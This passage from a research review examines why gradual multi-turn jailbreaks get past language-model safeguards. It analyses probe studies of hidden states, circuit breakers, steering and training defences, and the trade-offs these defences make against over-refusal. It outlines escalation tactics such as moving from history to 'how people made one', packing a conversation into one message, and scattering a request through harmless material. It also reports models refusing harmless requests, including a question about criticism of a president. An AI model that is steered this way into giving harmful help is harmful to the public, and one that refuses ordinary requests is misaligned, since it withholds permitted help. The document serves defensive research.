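Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft studied two versions of Llama 3 8B, the standard chat model and one with circuit breakers (extra training meant to interrupt harmful replies). Automated attacks that escalated gradually toward ten harmful goals succeeded 64.2% of the time against the standard model and 54.2% against the one with circuit breakers. The automated judges didn't always apply the team's definition of success, so the researchers conducted five successful conversations by hand and analysed those. One of them follows much the same path as the museum example, from history to variants to how people made one.

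They kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. In the museum example, this would mean giving the model only the third question and its reply, then adding the second exchange, then the first. The hidden states for the reply change each time because they depend on all the earlier text.

To interpret those states, the team trained a probe for each model on replies to single messages, 2,400 from a harmful collection and 2,400 from a harmless one. Each token was a separate example, labelled by the collection it came from. The probes correctly classified 99.7% of held-out tokens for the standard model and 99.9% for the one with circuit breakers.

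The probes usually labelled a much smaller share of tokens in the five conversations' final replies as harmful when the researchers included a single earlier exchange, and the share tended to keep falling as they added more. With the whole conversation included, the harmful replies lay closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones. The exception was a conversation about firearms, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest may differ from the harmful examples in the training data.

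One proposed explanation is that the model registers little harm late in a gradual conversation because no single message is explicitly harmful. On this account, its hidden states stay in the region of harmless text, so it complies. By the last turn, the model has all the context it needs to write the harmful answer but still represents that answer as harmless.

The probes' 99% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers split the data at random by token, not by reply. Tokens from the same reply could appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe could score well partly by matching test tokens to replies it was trained on.

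The choice of conversations matters more, because all five had succeeded against the model with circuit breakers, a defence that works by changing how the model represents harmful text. A conversation that produced hidden states like those of openly harmful text would probably have triggered the defence and been left out of the sample. For that model, at least, the result may partly reflect this selection.

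### Turns, earlier replies and content

Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed what came before the final reply, to find out which part of the conversation made the difference:

| What came before the final reply | Share of its tokens labelled harmful |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | low |
| The same conversation packed into one user message | almost the same |
| The full conversation with the model's earlier replies masked | higher in some cases, little changed in others |
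| The direct request alone | much higher |

Putting the whole conversation into one message removes the markers that identify which words were the model's own. This hardly changed the hidden states, and the model with circuit breakers still gave harmful help in four of the five cases, refusing only the one about firearms.

This experiment moves the model's earlier answers into the user's turn, so it comes close to testing whether Meincke and colleagues' result on commitment depends on the model having written those answers itself. Five conversations with one model can't rule out a small effect of authorship, but they suggest that the content of the history matters more than who seems to have written it.

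Masking stops the final reply from drawing directly on the model's earlier answers. In some conversations, the probes then labelled more tokens harmful, so the earlier answers had helped make the final reply look harmless. In the others, the final reply seems to have looked harmless mainly because of the user's questions.

The direct request had the most consistent effect, which raises doubt about what the probes measure. The final reply was identical in all four conditions, so a probe that measured the danger of its content should have produced about the same result each time. These probes were evidently responding to the context. Their harmful training examples were replies to harmful single requests, so they may have learned to detect traces of such a request in the hidden states of the reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may capture some difference other than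 the model's representation of harm.

### Conversations that become easier to tell apart

In a September 2026 study, Husieva and Alvarez used more models and more kinds of attack. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with three automated methods. One escalates gradually, one approaches the goal through characters connected with it, and one plans a strategy before the conversation begins. Each method made 20 attempts at every goal, with up to ten turns per attempt. For comparison, they also generated ordinary dialogues from harmless goals.

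The researchers measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's latest message, before the model started its reply. They calculated one harmfulness direction from goals given as single messages, another from the same goals after harmless filler turns, and a third from the last turns of full conversations. They used 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless ones on matching topics to calculate these directions, then tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection.

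Their measure of separation, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful conversations score 3 and 5 and two harmless ones score 1 and 4, the harmful one scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A direction that carried no information about harm would have an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

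Separation was weak in early turns and much stronger in middle and late turns, especially for the direction derived from full conversations. The increase was clearest for gradual escalation and for the attack that works through characters, and it was strongest in the models' middle to late layers.

The researchers also varied the context and found that the full history gave the best separation. Giving the model only the last message reduced separation, so the hidden states must contain information about harm from earlier turns. Packing the conversation into one message generally reduced it too, although the same change made almost no difference in the five conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. Turn boundaries may matter more at the end of the user's message than during the reply, or a direction drawn from conversations with separate turns may fit packed text less well.

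Separation could rise without models becoming more aware of hidden harm. Husieva and Alvarez point out that the attacker's later messages may be blunter. Bluntness can't be the whole explanation, because then removing the history and testing only the last message would have made no difference. It could still produce much of the rise from one turn to the next.

Part of the signal may also reflect the attacker's style, since a signal that tracked harm alone should have varied less between kinds of attack. Each direction worked best on the kind of attack it came from, and directions from different kinds were fairly different. The direction for the attack in which the attacker plans ahead was close to perpendicular to the other two.

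Topic could also affect the results on the test goals. The training goals came in matched pairs, but the harmless test goals include how to cook a turkey and why Napoleon invaded Russia. A direction that responded to crime or violence as a topic would separate these from the harmful goals without detecting harmful purpose.

The weak separation in early turns may not be a failure, because the first question in the museum example isn't harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) labels each exchange as a whole but weights the training so that a probe can classify the opening as harmless with high confidence if only the later context makes the exchange harmful. A good harm detector should therefore often give a low score at first and a high score later.

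### The link to refusal

Husieva and Alvarez also report that the harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with a direction related to refusal. This second direction is the difference between attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed, according to a judge's score of the final reply. An attack can fail because the model refused, but also because its answer was too vague to be useful. The weak alignment agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found in single messages, but it is limited evidence that models recognise harm without acting on it, because the second direction doesn't isolate refusal.

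Both groups consisted of attacks with harmful goals, so subtracting one average from the other would cancel out much of what makes a conversation harmful. The researchers also took this direction from a different token, the marker that ends the user's turn. Some of the weak alignment may come from these choices.

The result still suggests that a strong enough harm signal doesn't always lead to refusal. If it did, failed attacks should have had stronger harm signals than successful ones, and the two directions would have pointed in clearly opposite ways, which they didn't. However, the study didn't change the hidden states, so it can't show whether the harm signal influenced the outcome.

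### How both results can be true

The two studies measured different things about the hidden states. Suppose that harmful single messages average 5 along the harmfulness direction and harmless ones average 1, so a probe's threshold is set at 3. Late in a conversation, harmful cases might average 2.5 and harmless ones 0. The probe would then label most of the harmful conversations harmless, as in the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Yet nearly every harmful conversation could still score higher than nearly every harmless one, which would give an AUROC close to 1. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no harmless conversations for comparison, so they could not have detected that both groups had shifted.

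The information about harm might also move to a different direction in the hidden state. Suppose harmful and harmless conversations both average 2 on the first number of the hidden state, but harmful ones average 4 on the second number and harmless ones average 1. A probe that relies on the first number would not distinguish the two groups, but a direction calculated from conversations would.

The studies also measured different tokens, but this difference doesn't explain their conflicting results by itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the reply, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the user's message just before it. The difference would explain the conflict if the harm signal were strong before the reply and weak during it. Chua and colleagues found the reverse for reworded single messages. The pattern varied by attack, however, so gradual conversations could differ again.

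The choice of layer may also affect the result. For the standard model, Bullwinkel and colleagues used the last layer, whose output the model turns almost directly into probabilities for the next token. In that layer, harmful instructions written as a history lesson may look much like a harmless history lesson, even if a middle layer contains information about harm.

### Missing information or a misreading

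If the hidden states contain the information but a detector trained on direct requests misreads it, other detectors should be able to find it there. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. The Google DeepMind team built probes that use the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The test data included conversations that start harmless or ambiguous and escalate until they are openly malicious, as well as similar conversations about security that never become malicious.

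| Detector | Short attacks missed | Escalating conversations missed | False alarms on similar harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, highest average in a short window | 8.58% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the text | 8.58% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

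The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. It missed 63.32% of the escalating conversations, over four times its miss rate for short attacks. Averaging can cause these misses even if no information about the harm is lost. If 900 tokens from harmless turns score −1 and 100 tokens from a harmful turn score 4, the average is −0.5, and the probe labels the whole conversation harmless.

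The second probe is trained the same way, but it keeps a running average over the latest tokens and takes the highest value. It missed only 5.41% of the escalating conversations, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless ones. Much of what it detected was therefore probably just talk about security.

The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, is better evidence. It missed far fewer escalating conversations than the simple average and raised fewer false alarms, so the hidden states must have contained information about harm that the simplest probe did not use.

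This supports the idea of a misreading, with some reservations. Kramár and colleagues included conversations in the training data for all their probes, so they didn't test any trained only on direct requests. Their escalating conversations end in open malice, unlike the museum example. The false-alarm rates are also rough because they seem to come from only 61 harmless conversations, since they are all multiples of about 1.64%.

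Other work on probes suggests the same. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which studies attempts to extract private information, reports that probes built for single messages do not carry over directly to conversations because hidden states drift further with each turn, so it tracks how the states change between turns. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) finds that a probe detects malicious inputs more easily when they are followed by an instruction to classify them, though it tested only single-turn inputs. A model may contain information about harm that a probe can read easily only when the task calls for a judgement.

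But a probe can fail on new data even without a conversation. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for a small Gemma model was 98.8% accurate on the kind of data it had trained on and 7.5% accurate on another set of harmful requests, all of them single messages. The probes that Bullwinkel and colleagues used might likewise have mislabelled many unfamiliar harmful texts, whether or not a conversation came first. Their results did vary with the length of the history, which we wouldn't expect from a general weakness on unfamiliar text, but a longer history also made the input less like the probes' training data.

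On balance, the evidence suggests that the model keeps some information about harm late in a conversation and that the failed probes misread it, at least when the harm becomes fairly explicit by the end. An outside detector could probably find this information, but refusal depends on how the model's later layers use it. Refusal training on direct requests may have trained those layers to detect it in the same narrow way as the failed probes.

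### One harmless exchange before a direct request

In one check, *ALTSTEER* (August 2026) measured a refusal signal instead of a harm signal. The researchers placed one harmless exchange on a related topic before each of 200 harmful requests. They then counted how often the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B at the final token was positively aligned with its refusal direction, averaged over all layers.

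The share fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%, a net change of seven requests. It fell from 94% to 88% on one of the two test sets and from 92% to 91% on the other. One friendly exchange therefore does little to weaken the refusal signal when the user then asks openly for harmful help.

The study describes this setting as minimal. The last message was still a direct request, so the test leaves out the indirect requests that make indirect conversations difficult. It also can't show what would happen after eight or ten turns, or after the kind of gradual steering that worked against GPT-4o in the survey by Li and colleagues.

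### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed the harm signal during a gradual conversation to see whether refusal returned. Doing so would test whether a weak signal causes the failure or only accompanies it.

Researchers would start with gradual conversations in which a model gives help that it refuses when asked directly. Experts should confirm that the final answers are too dangerous to give to any stranger. Each conversation would need a harmless counterpart with the same topic, length and rate of change.

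The next step is to measure the harm signal for the direct request and give the conversation the same level. If h is a hidden state late in the conversation, v is the harmfulness direction with length 1, and s is the level for the direct request, the new state is

h′ = h + (s − h·v)v.

If the signal is 1 in the conversation and 4 for the direct request, raising it to the direct request's level adds 3v and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Matching this natural level avoids adding too much, which was a risk in earlier steering experiments.

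*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) uses this kind of design to study a related problem, in which models carry out harmful requests when they have access to software tools. The paper replaces the strength of the refusal signal with its value from a matching prompt without tools, then counts how many unsafe actions the model no longer takes. The same procedure would work with a conversation and its matching direct request.

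*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment, but it used single messages and small models. An attack had almost eliminated refusals in a small Qwen model. Adding the harmfulness direction during the model's reply brought refusals back in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. With the same intervention, the model refused 12% of harmless requests. Adding the harm signal can therefore restore some refusals.

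A study of conversations would need controls like Kwon's. Random directions restored anywhere from 0% to 60% of refusals, so a single one would be a poor comparison. Replacing the whole hidden state with one from harmful requests restored every refusal, but so did replacing it with one from harmless requests, which means the change had simply disrupted the attack. Adding the direction over the first half of the reply restored 42% of refusals, while adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Adding it to the prompt had no effect.

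The explanations predict different results for gradual conversations. If the conversation keeps the harm signal low, as Bullwinkel and colleagues propose, raising it to the level of a direct request should restore many refusals without causing refusals in matching harmless conversations. If the signal is already that high and the model still complies, recognizing harm is no longer leading to refusal, and strengthening the refusal direction should work better. If neither change helps until researchers also remove the model's earlier helpful answers, those answers are probably outweighing both the harm signal and the refusal direction.

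Researchers should run the test twice, once with a direction drawn from direct requests and once with a direction drawn from conversations. A model might have a strong signal along the conversation direction that doesn't make it refuse, while a small push along the direct-request direction makes it refuse again. The model would then contain the information about harm, but in a form that refusal training had never connected to refusing.

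Weakening the harm signal would be as useful a test here as for direct requests. In conversations where the model refuses, researchers could lower the signal to the level found in successful gradual attacks. If the model still refused, the result would be hard to interpret, because Husieva and Alvarez found different directions for different kinds of attack. Lowering the signal along one direction could leave enough information in the others to trigger a refusal.

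## Does wider training teach harm or only more request forms?

If refusal training taught a model what harm is, the model should resist kinds of attack it never met in training and still answer harmless requests. If it taught only more forms of request, the model should resist only attacks that resemble its training examples. Researchers can check this by testing the model on held-out attack families, which are kinds of attack they keep out of training. They also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass any test of attacks.

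Chua and colleagues applied RepBend, a defence that changes a model's hidden states, to Qwen 2.5 7B. Attacks then succeeded only 1.9% of the time, but the model also refused every harmless request in two test sets.

Training a model against one form of attack can leave it much less protected against others. In an older defence, developers trained a version of Mistral 7B against a single attack, which adds an optimised string of text to a request. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that this attack succeeded 7.8% of the time against that model, compared with 88.7% against a Mistral model with ordinary refusal training. Two attacks in which a language model rewords the request still succeeded 59.9% and 68.7% of the time, down from 69.5% and 85.8%. Some other attacks became much less effective, so the model had learned to resist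 more than a single form, but it hadn't learned to refuse harm in general.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to work regardless of how a request looks. Whatever the attack, the model must eventually write the harmful text, so they reasoned that disrupting the hidden states that produce it should work even against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The training uses one set of harmful texts and another of ordinary conversations and other material that the model should treat as before. Suppose h is the original model's hidden state for a harmful text and h′ is the trained model's. The loss for that text is

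max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where cos is the cosine similarity. At the start, h and h′ might both be (4, 0), which gives a loss of 1. Training could move h′ to (0, 4), which is perpendicular to h and gives a loss of 0. The model can then no longer continue the harmful text normally, and sometimes it produces gibberish. For ordinary text, the loss is the distance between h and h′, so training keeps them close together.

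Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, which made it hard to obtain the hidden states that the method needed to change. Zou and colleagues found it practical to remove the requests from the harmful examples. A model can hardly learn what a harmful request looks like from the replies alone.

On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, though the training used none of the attacks. That average includes plain requests with no attack, and without them the rate fell from 40.9% to 4.1%. Scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed.

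The protection was much weaker against gradual escalation. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, it lowered the success rate only from 64.2% to 54.2%, a relative cut of 16%, compared with about 90% for single messages. The two studies used different goals and judges, so 3.8% and 54.2% aren't directly comparable, but each study measured its cut against its own undefended model. The 16% is uncertain because two of the ten goals accounted for most of the drop.

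This result casts doubt on an assumption behind circuit breakers, that a harmful text produces similar hidden states whatever came before it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes gave very different readings for the same reply, depending on the conversation. In a gradual conversation, the model may therefore write harmful text from hidden states that the training never changed.

Training on conversations seems to help, though many attacks still work. Two papers applied a related defence, X-Boundary, to Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on the human-written conversations from 2024. In *TRACE* (Li and colleagues), training on 400 single-message examples reduced the attack success rate only from 67.97% to 65.48%. In *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), training on conversations from five attack families reduced it from 62% to 48%. The papers used different judges and training procedures, so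 this isn't a controlled comparison.

### Four hundred single messages

In *TRACE*, Li and colleagues kept the single-message data but changed which parts of each answer the training emphasised. The data contained no conversations, so every conversational attack in their tests was of a type absent from training.

In a typical refusal, a word such as "cannot" makes the refusal explicit, but the tokens before it have already set the reply's course. To give those tokens credit, the method compares the original model with a copy that lacks the refusal direction. For each token j of the safe answer, r_j is the log-probability under the original model minus the log-probability under the copy. A high value means that the token depends heavily on the refusal direction. The token's score also includes part of the scores that follow:

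G_j = r_j + 0.5G_{j+1}.

If three tokens have r values of 0.2, 2 and 0, their scores are 1.2, 2 and 0, so the first token gets much of the credit for the second. Training then gives more weight to tokens with high scores.

In the rejected, harmful answer, the method selects at most ten positions where the model's probability for the answer's token has risen most, or fallen least, compared with the original model. At each position, it trains against that token and its likely alternatives, because the model could otherwise use a synonym. A further penalty discourages changes that might damage the model's other abilities.

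In the paper's main results, the average success rate of seven conversational attacks across five models fell from 52.81% to 28.98%. The 52.81% is for models trained with W-DOOR, an earlier method, while untrained models averaged about 57%. The results seem to contain a copying error. The untrained Qwen 3.5 27B has the same seven rates as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and most of W-DOOR's rates for Qwen 3.6 27B also match those for Llama. The average for the three smaller models fell from 59.5% to 27.0%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the suspect Qwen rows.

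The rival methods used the same 400 refusal examples, so extra examples can't explain this improvement. On Llama 3.1 8B, five of the seven rivals made the model more vulnerable to conversational attacks. Direct preference optimisation alone reduced the average attack success rate only from 59.87% to 58.91%, but adding the new token weights reduced it to 41.25%. Since these weights come from the refusal direction, the method probably strengthens the model's existing refusal mechanism so that it works in more situations.

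Some of those situations are harmless. Llama refused 17.23% of the safe requests in XSTest after training, up from 5.48%. Varying the strength of the penalty produced a clear trade-off:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Conversational attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.87% | 5.48% |
| W-DOOR | 59.28% | 11.75% |
| *TRACE*, lowest setting | 31.32% | 12.15% |
| *TRACE*, standard setting | 27.14% | 17.23% |
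| *TRACE*, highest setting | 23.63% | 47.52% |

The comparison with W-DOOR is the best evidence that the model did more than become cautious. At its lowest setting, *TRACE* led to about as much over-refusal as W-DOOR, but attacks succeeded about half as often. Raising *TRACE* to its highest setting prevented relatively few further attacks and made the model refuse nearly half of the harmless requests.

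However, Li and colleagues chose the settings for Llama by looking at results on the same attacks, so the attacks influenced development even though they weren't in the training data. This is less worrying because four other models also improved with similar settings.

Some refusals that counted as successful defences were also mistakes. In one published conversation, a user asked which of the common criticisms of political leaders were most often made of the current president. The model refused, as if criticism were illegal or harmful, and the judge recorded a failed attack.

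One attack still succeeded 76.73% of the time against Qwen 3.5 9B. It used about 70 turns for each goal, and one unsafe reply was enough for success, so a model that gave unsafe replies on about 2% of turns would produce a similar success rate.

### Training on conversations

*SaFeR-Steer* provides a more direct comparison of training data. Its researchers trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, on either single messages or conversations. The model reads images as well as text. They then scored it in conversations, where higher scores are better:

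| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55 | 27.13 |
| Single messages, example answers only | 21.77 | 41.92 |
| Single messages, followed by reinforcement learning | 17.14 | 32.39 |
| Conversations, example answers only | 41.61 | 57.57 |
| Conversations, followed by reinforcement learning | 55.54 | 70.24 |

Reinforcement learning made the model safer in conversation when it was trained on conversations, but less safe when it was trained on single messages. In the conversation training, a second model acted as a tutor, playing the user, scoring each reply and adapting its next message to the weaknesses it found. The training therefore included situations that the model's own replies had created. Ross and colleagues used a similar approach with programs that learn by copying an expert.

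The reward combined the average score for a conversation with the score of its worst turn, so one bad reply lowered the reward more than it lowered the average. For example, if four replies score 1, 1, 1 and 0, their average is 0.75, but giving equal weight to the average and the worst turn makes the reward 0.375.

The full method also improved the model's safety score on single messages, from 48.30 to 81.84, and its helpfulness from 45.86 to 70.77. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for conversations, because a single message needed a perfect score to pass, while a conversation needed a high average.

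Wider coverage could explain much of this, since the training and test conversations came from the same automated pipeline. SafeMT is a better test because its conversations came from another team. The safety score on SafeMT rose from 42.26 to 67.02, which closed 43% of the gap to a perfect score. The full method closed 49% of the gap on test conversations from the training pipeline. Most of the improvement carried over to conversations from another source, though the attacks in them may still resemble those in training.

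### Reasoning before the reply

Another approach trains the model to reason about harm before it answers. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains models to reason over written safety principles, and OpenAI's safe-completion training begins in a similar way. These principles can describe harm without listing the forms a request might take, so a model that applied them well should be able to handle unfamiliar conversations.

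A model may also reach a decision first and then produce reasoning that supports it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that models often stay strongly biased towards their initial decision, even when parts of the reasoning look like real deliberation. If the initial decision depends on how a request looks, adding reasoning may not remove that dependence.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in a separate paper, also called *TRACE*. Before each reply, their model lists signs of manipulation from a set of 11, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then makes the best case that the user is innocent and the best case that the user is malicious, and rates how plausible each is. From these it derives a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers cautiously or declines.

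The training data contained 4,000 conversations from five attack families, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive topics. A stronger model wrote the example reasoning. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate risk scores, correct lists of signs and replies that fitted the situation.

On the five families in the training data, the average attack success rate fell from 79.0% to 12.5%. On two held-out families, it fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. The model answered harmless requests about as often as before (93.3%, compared with 93.0%). The same training on Qwen3 8B produced a similar drop across all seven families.

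Miah and colleagues tested other defences on the same attacks. STAIR, which trains a model to reason about the safety of individual prompts, lowered the attacks' average success rate from 74.9% to 31.4%. But the model fully answered only 53.1% of harmless requests, so much of its safety may have come from refusing too often. A filter called NBF, which checks for conversations drifting into an unsafe region, cut one attack's success rate from 86.7% to 7.5% but another's only from 90.8% to 85.8%. We would expect such uneven results from a defence that had learned particular forms of request.

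The held-out families were not entirely new to the model that Miah and colleagues trained. One relies on the foot-in-the-door effect, and the model's list of signs already included gradual escalation and drew on the original psychological study of that effect. The researchers acknowledge that new tactics may fall outside the list and that an attacker who knew the list could try to avoid every sign.

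Ma and colleagues use a simpler format. The model briefly assesses the user's intent, writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. The decision comes before the reply because opening tokens strongly influence what follows. In reinforcement learning, a rule rewards the model if its decision at the last turn matches the conversation's known label, harmful or harmless. This avoids training on a judge's mistakes.

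Instructing Qwen3 8B to use the format, without further training, raised the average share of safe replies across five test sets from 46.1% to 71.8%. The model must already have been able to recognise many of these attacks, which is what we would expect if models recognise harm without acting on it. But with the instruction, it also refused 14.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 7.2%. The instruction helped Llama much less.

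Training produced larger gains. On three sets of conversations that were absent from the training data, Llama's share of unsafe replies changed as follows:

| Test conversations | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| *MultiBreak* (machine-written scripts) | 40.2% | 3.4% |
| CoSafe | 15.1% | 1.6% |
| Human-written attacks from 2024 | 62.0% | 41.5% |

The model still failed on many of the human-written attacks, even though two of the five training families use tactics from the study that collected those attacks. Refusals of harmless requests in XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4%, and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen3 8B. The harmless training conversations matched the harmful ones in length and general form, but this evidently didn't prevent over-refusal on single messages.

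### Linking harm and refusal

Chua and colleagues train the hidden states directly. Their method, HARC, uses the harmfulness and refusal directions, which they had found to come apart during attacks. Let p be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and q the similarity between the state just before the reply and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the loss is

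max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q),

where m is the level that both signals should reach. With m = 0.5, a request that registers as harmful (p = 0.5) but triggers no refusal (q = −0.1) has a loss of 0.6. For a harmless request, the loss penalises either signal if it rises above zero. The training applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the reply, teaches refusals by example and keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

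This formula raises both signals on examples that researchers have labelled harmful, but it doesn't make one signal cause the other. However, Chua and colleagues recalculate the two directions during training, and by the end they are much closer together in the trained layers.

The HARC evaluation used four attacks that disguise a request, for example as code or within a story, and that were not in the training data. The attacks' average success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen.

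Ordinary training on the same examples reduced the success rate to 15.7% on Llama and 25.7% on Qwen, but raised over-refusal to 23.9% and 33.9%. HARC produced models that were better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Wider coverage of request forms can hardly explain this difference, since both methods used the same data.

HARC still depends on the model already recognising requests as harmful. The attack that hides requests in code barely registered as harmful, and its success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues suggest including such attacks when calculating the directions. That might work, but it would cover only one more form of request.

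The HARC experiments also did not include gradual conversations or attackers who know how the method works. If a harm signal is present at the last turn of a conversation, HARC could help turn it into a refusal. But Husieva and Alvarez's results suggest that a direction derived from single requests might pick up too little of that signal.

### Filters that read the whole exchange

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers exploited this separation by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in coded terms that made sense only alongside the request.

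Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with one that checks the model's reply as it is written, in the context of the whole conversation. The new classifier was of the same kind and had no special training on complete exchanges, which suggests that what it had learned about dangerous content carried over fairly easily to a wider context.

They then paid testers to look for weaknesses. They counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 to the new one, or about 0.019 and 0.009 per thousand. This difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, we would expect about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries, with roughly a 20% chance of finding two or fewer. A cheaper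 version with two stages had five weaknesses in 569,000 queries, which makes a real improvement more likely.

The final system, which Anthropic described in January 2026, screens every exchange with a probe and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system, and used less than one-fortieth of the compute of the first classifier that read whole exchanges.

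These tests are closer to real attacks than a fixed benchmark because the testers could invent new methods. But they covered only a narrow group of extreme dangers, where almost any detailed answer is unacceptable. The same approach would be harder to apply to ordinary scripts or emails that are harmful only because of the user's purpose. Experts outside the paid programme also found attacks that worked broadly against the two-stage version, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

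### Four methods on one model

Four of the training studies used Llama 3.1 8B and measured over-refusal with XSTest, so it is possible to set their results side by side:

| What the training added | Training attacks | Held-out tests | Attack success | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token weights (Li) | None, only direct requests | Seven conversational attacks | 59.9% → 27.1% | 5.5% → 17.2% |
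| A decision before the reply (Ma) | Five conversational families | Three sets of conversations | 39.1% → 15.5% | 10.0% → 20.4% |
| Signs of manipulation and two readings of intent (Miah) | Five conversational families | Two conversational families | 64.6% → 19.6% | 7.2% → 6.4% |
| Stronger harm and refusal signals (Chua) | None, only direct requests | Four attacks with disguised requests | 43.0% → 9.2% | 10.9% → 3.5% |

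The studies use different attacks and judges, so the table can't rank the methods. Even the untrained model's refusal rate on XSTest varies from 5.5% to 10.9% between studies, so differences of a few points are not informative. For Miah and colleagues, the last column counts every request that the model did not answer fully.

Miah and colleagues' method comes closest to passing both parts of the test in conversation. It cut attack success by about 70% on the held-out families, compared with 84% on those in training, with no increase in over-refusal. Because the families are similar, the model may have learned to recognize a broad set of manipulative tactics rather than harm itself. That would still be much more useful than learning a list of request forms.

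HARC passes both parts for disguised requests, but we don't know whether it would for gradual conversations. Li and colleagues have the clearest evidence that training on direct requests can carry over to conversations, though part of their gain came from a general increase in refusals. In Ma and colleagues' work, over-refusal rose and some human-written attacks still succeeded, which suggests that wider coverage explains more of the gain. *SaFeR-Steer* also shows that training on conversations helps, and its result on SafeMT suggests some generalisation beyond its training conversations.

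XSTest contains only single messages, so it can't show whether a model has learned to refuse whenever a conversation moves from an object's history to how people made it. A model could learn this and might still do well on attacks and on XSTest, yet refuse the curious visitor in the museum example. Miah and colleagues trained on harmless conversations about sensitive topics to avoid this kind of error, but their published over-refusal scores also come from single messages. To detect it, researchers would need harmless conversations that follow the same path as the attacks and end in a question the model should answer.
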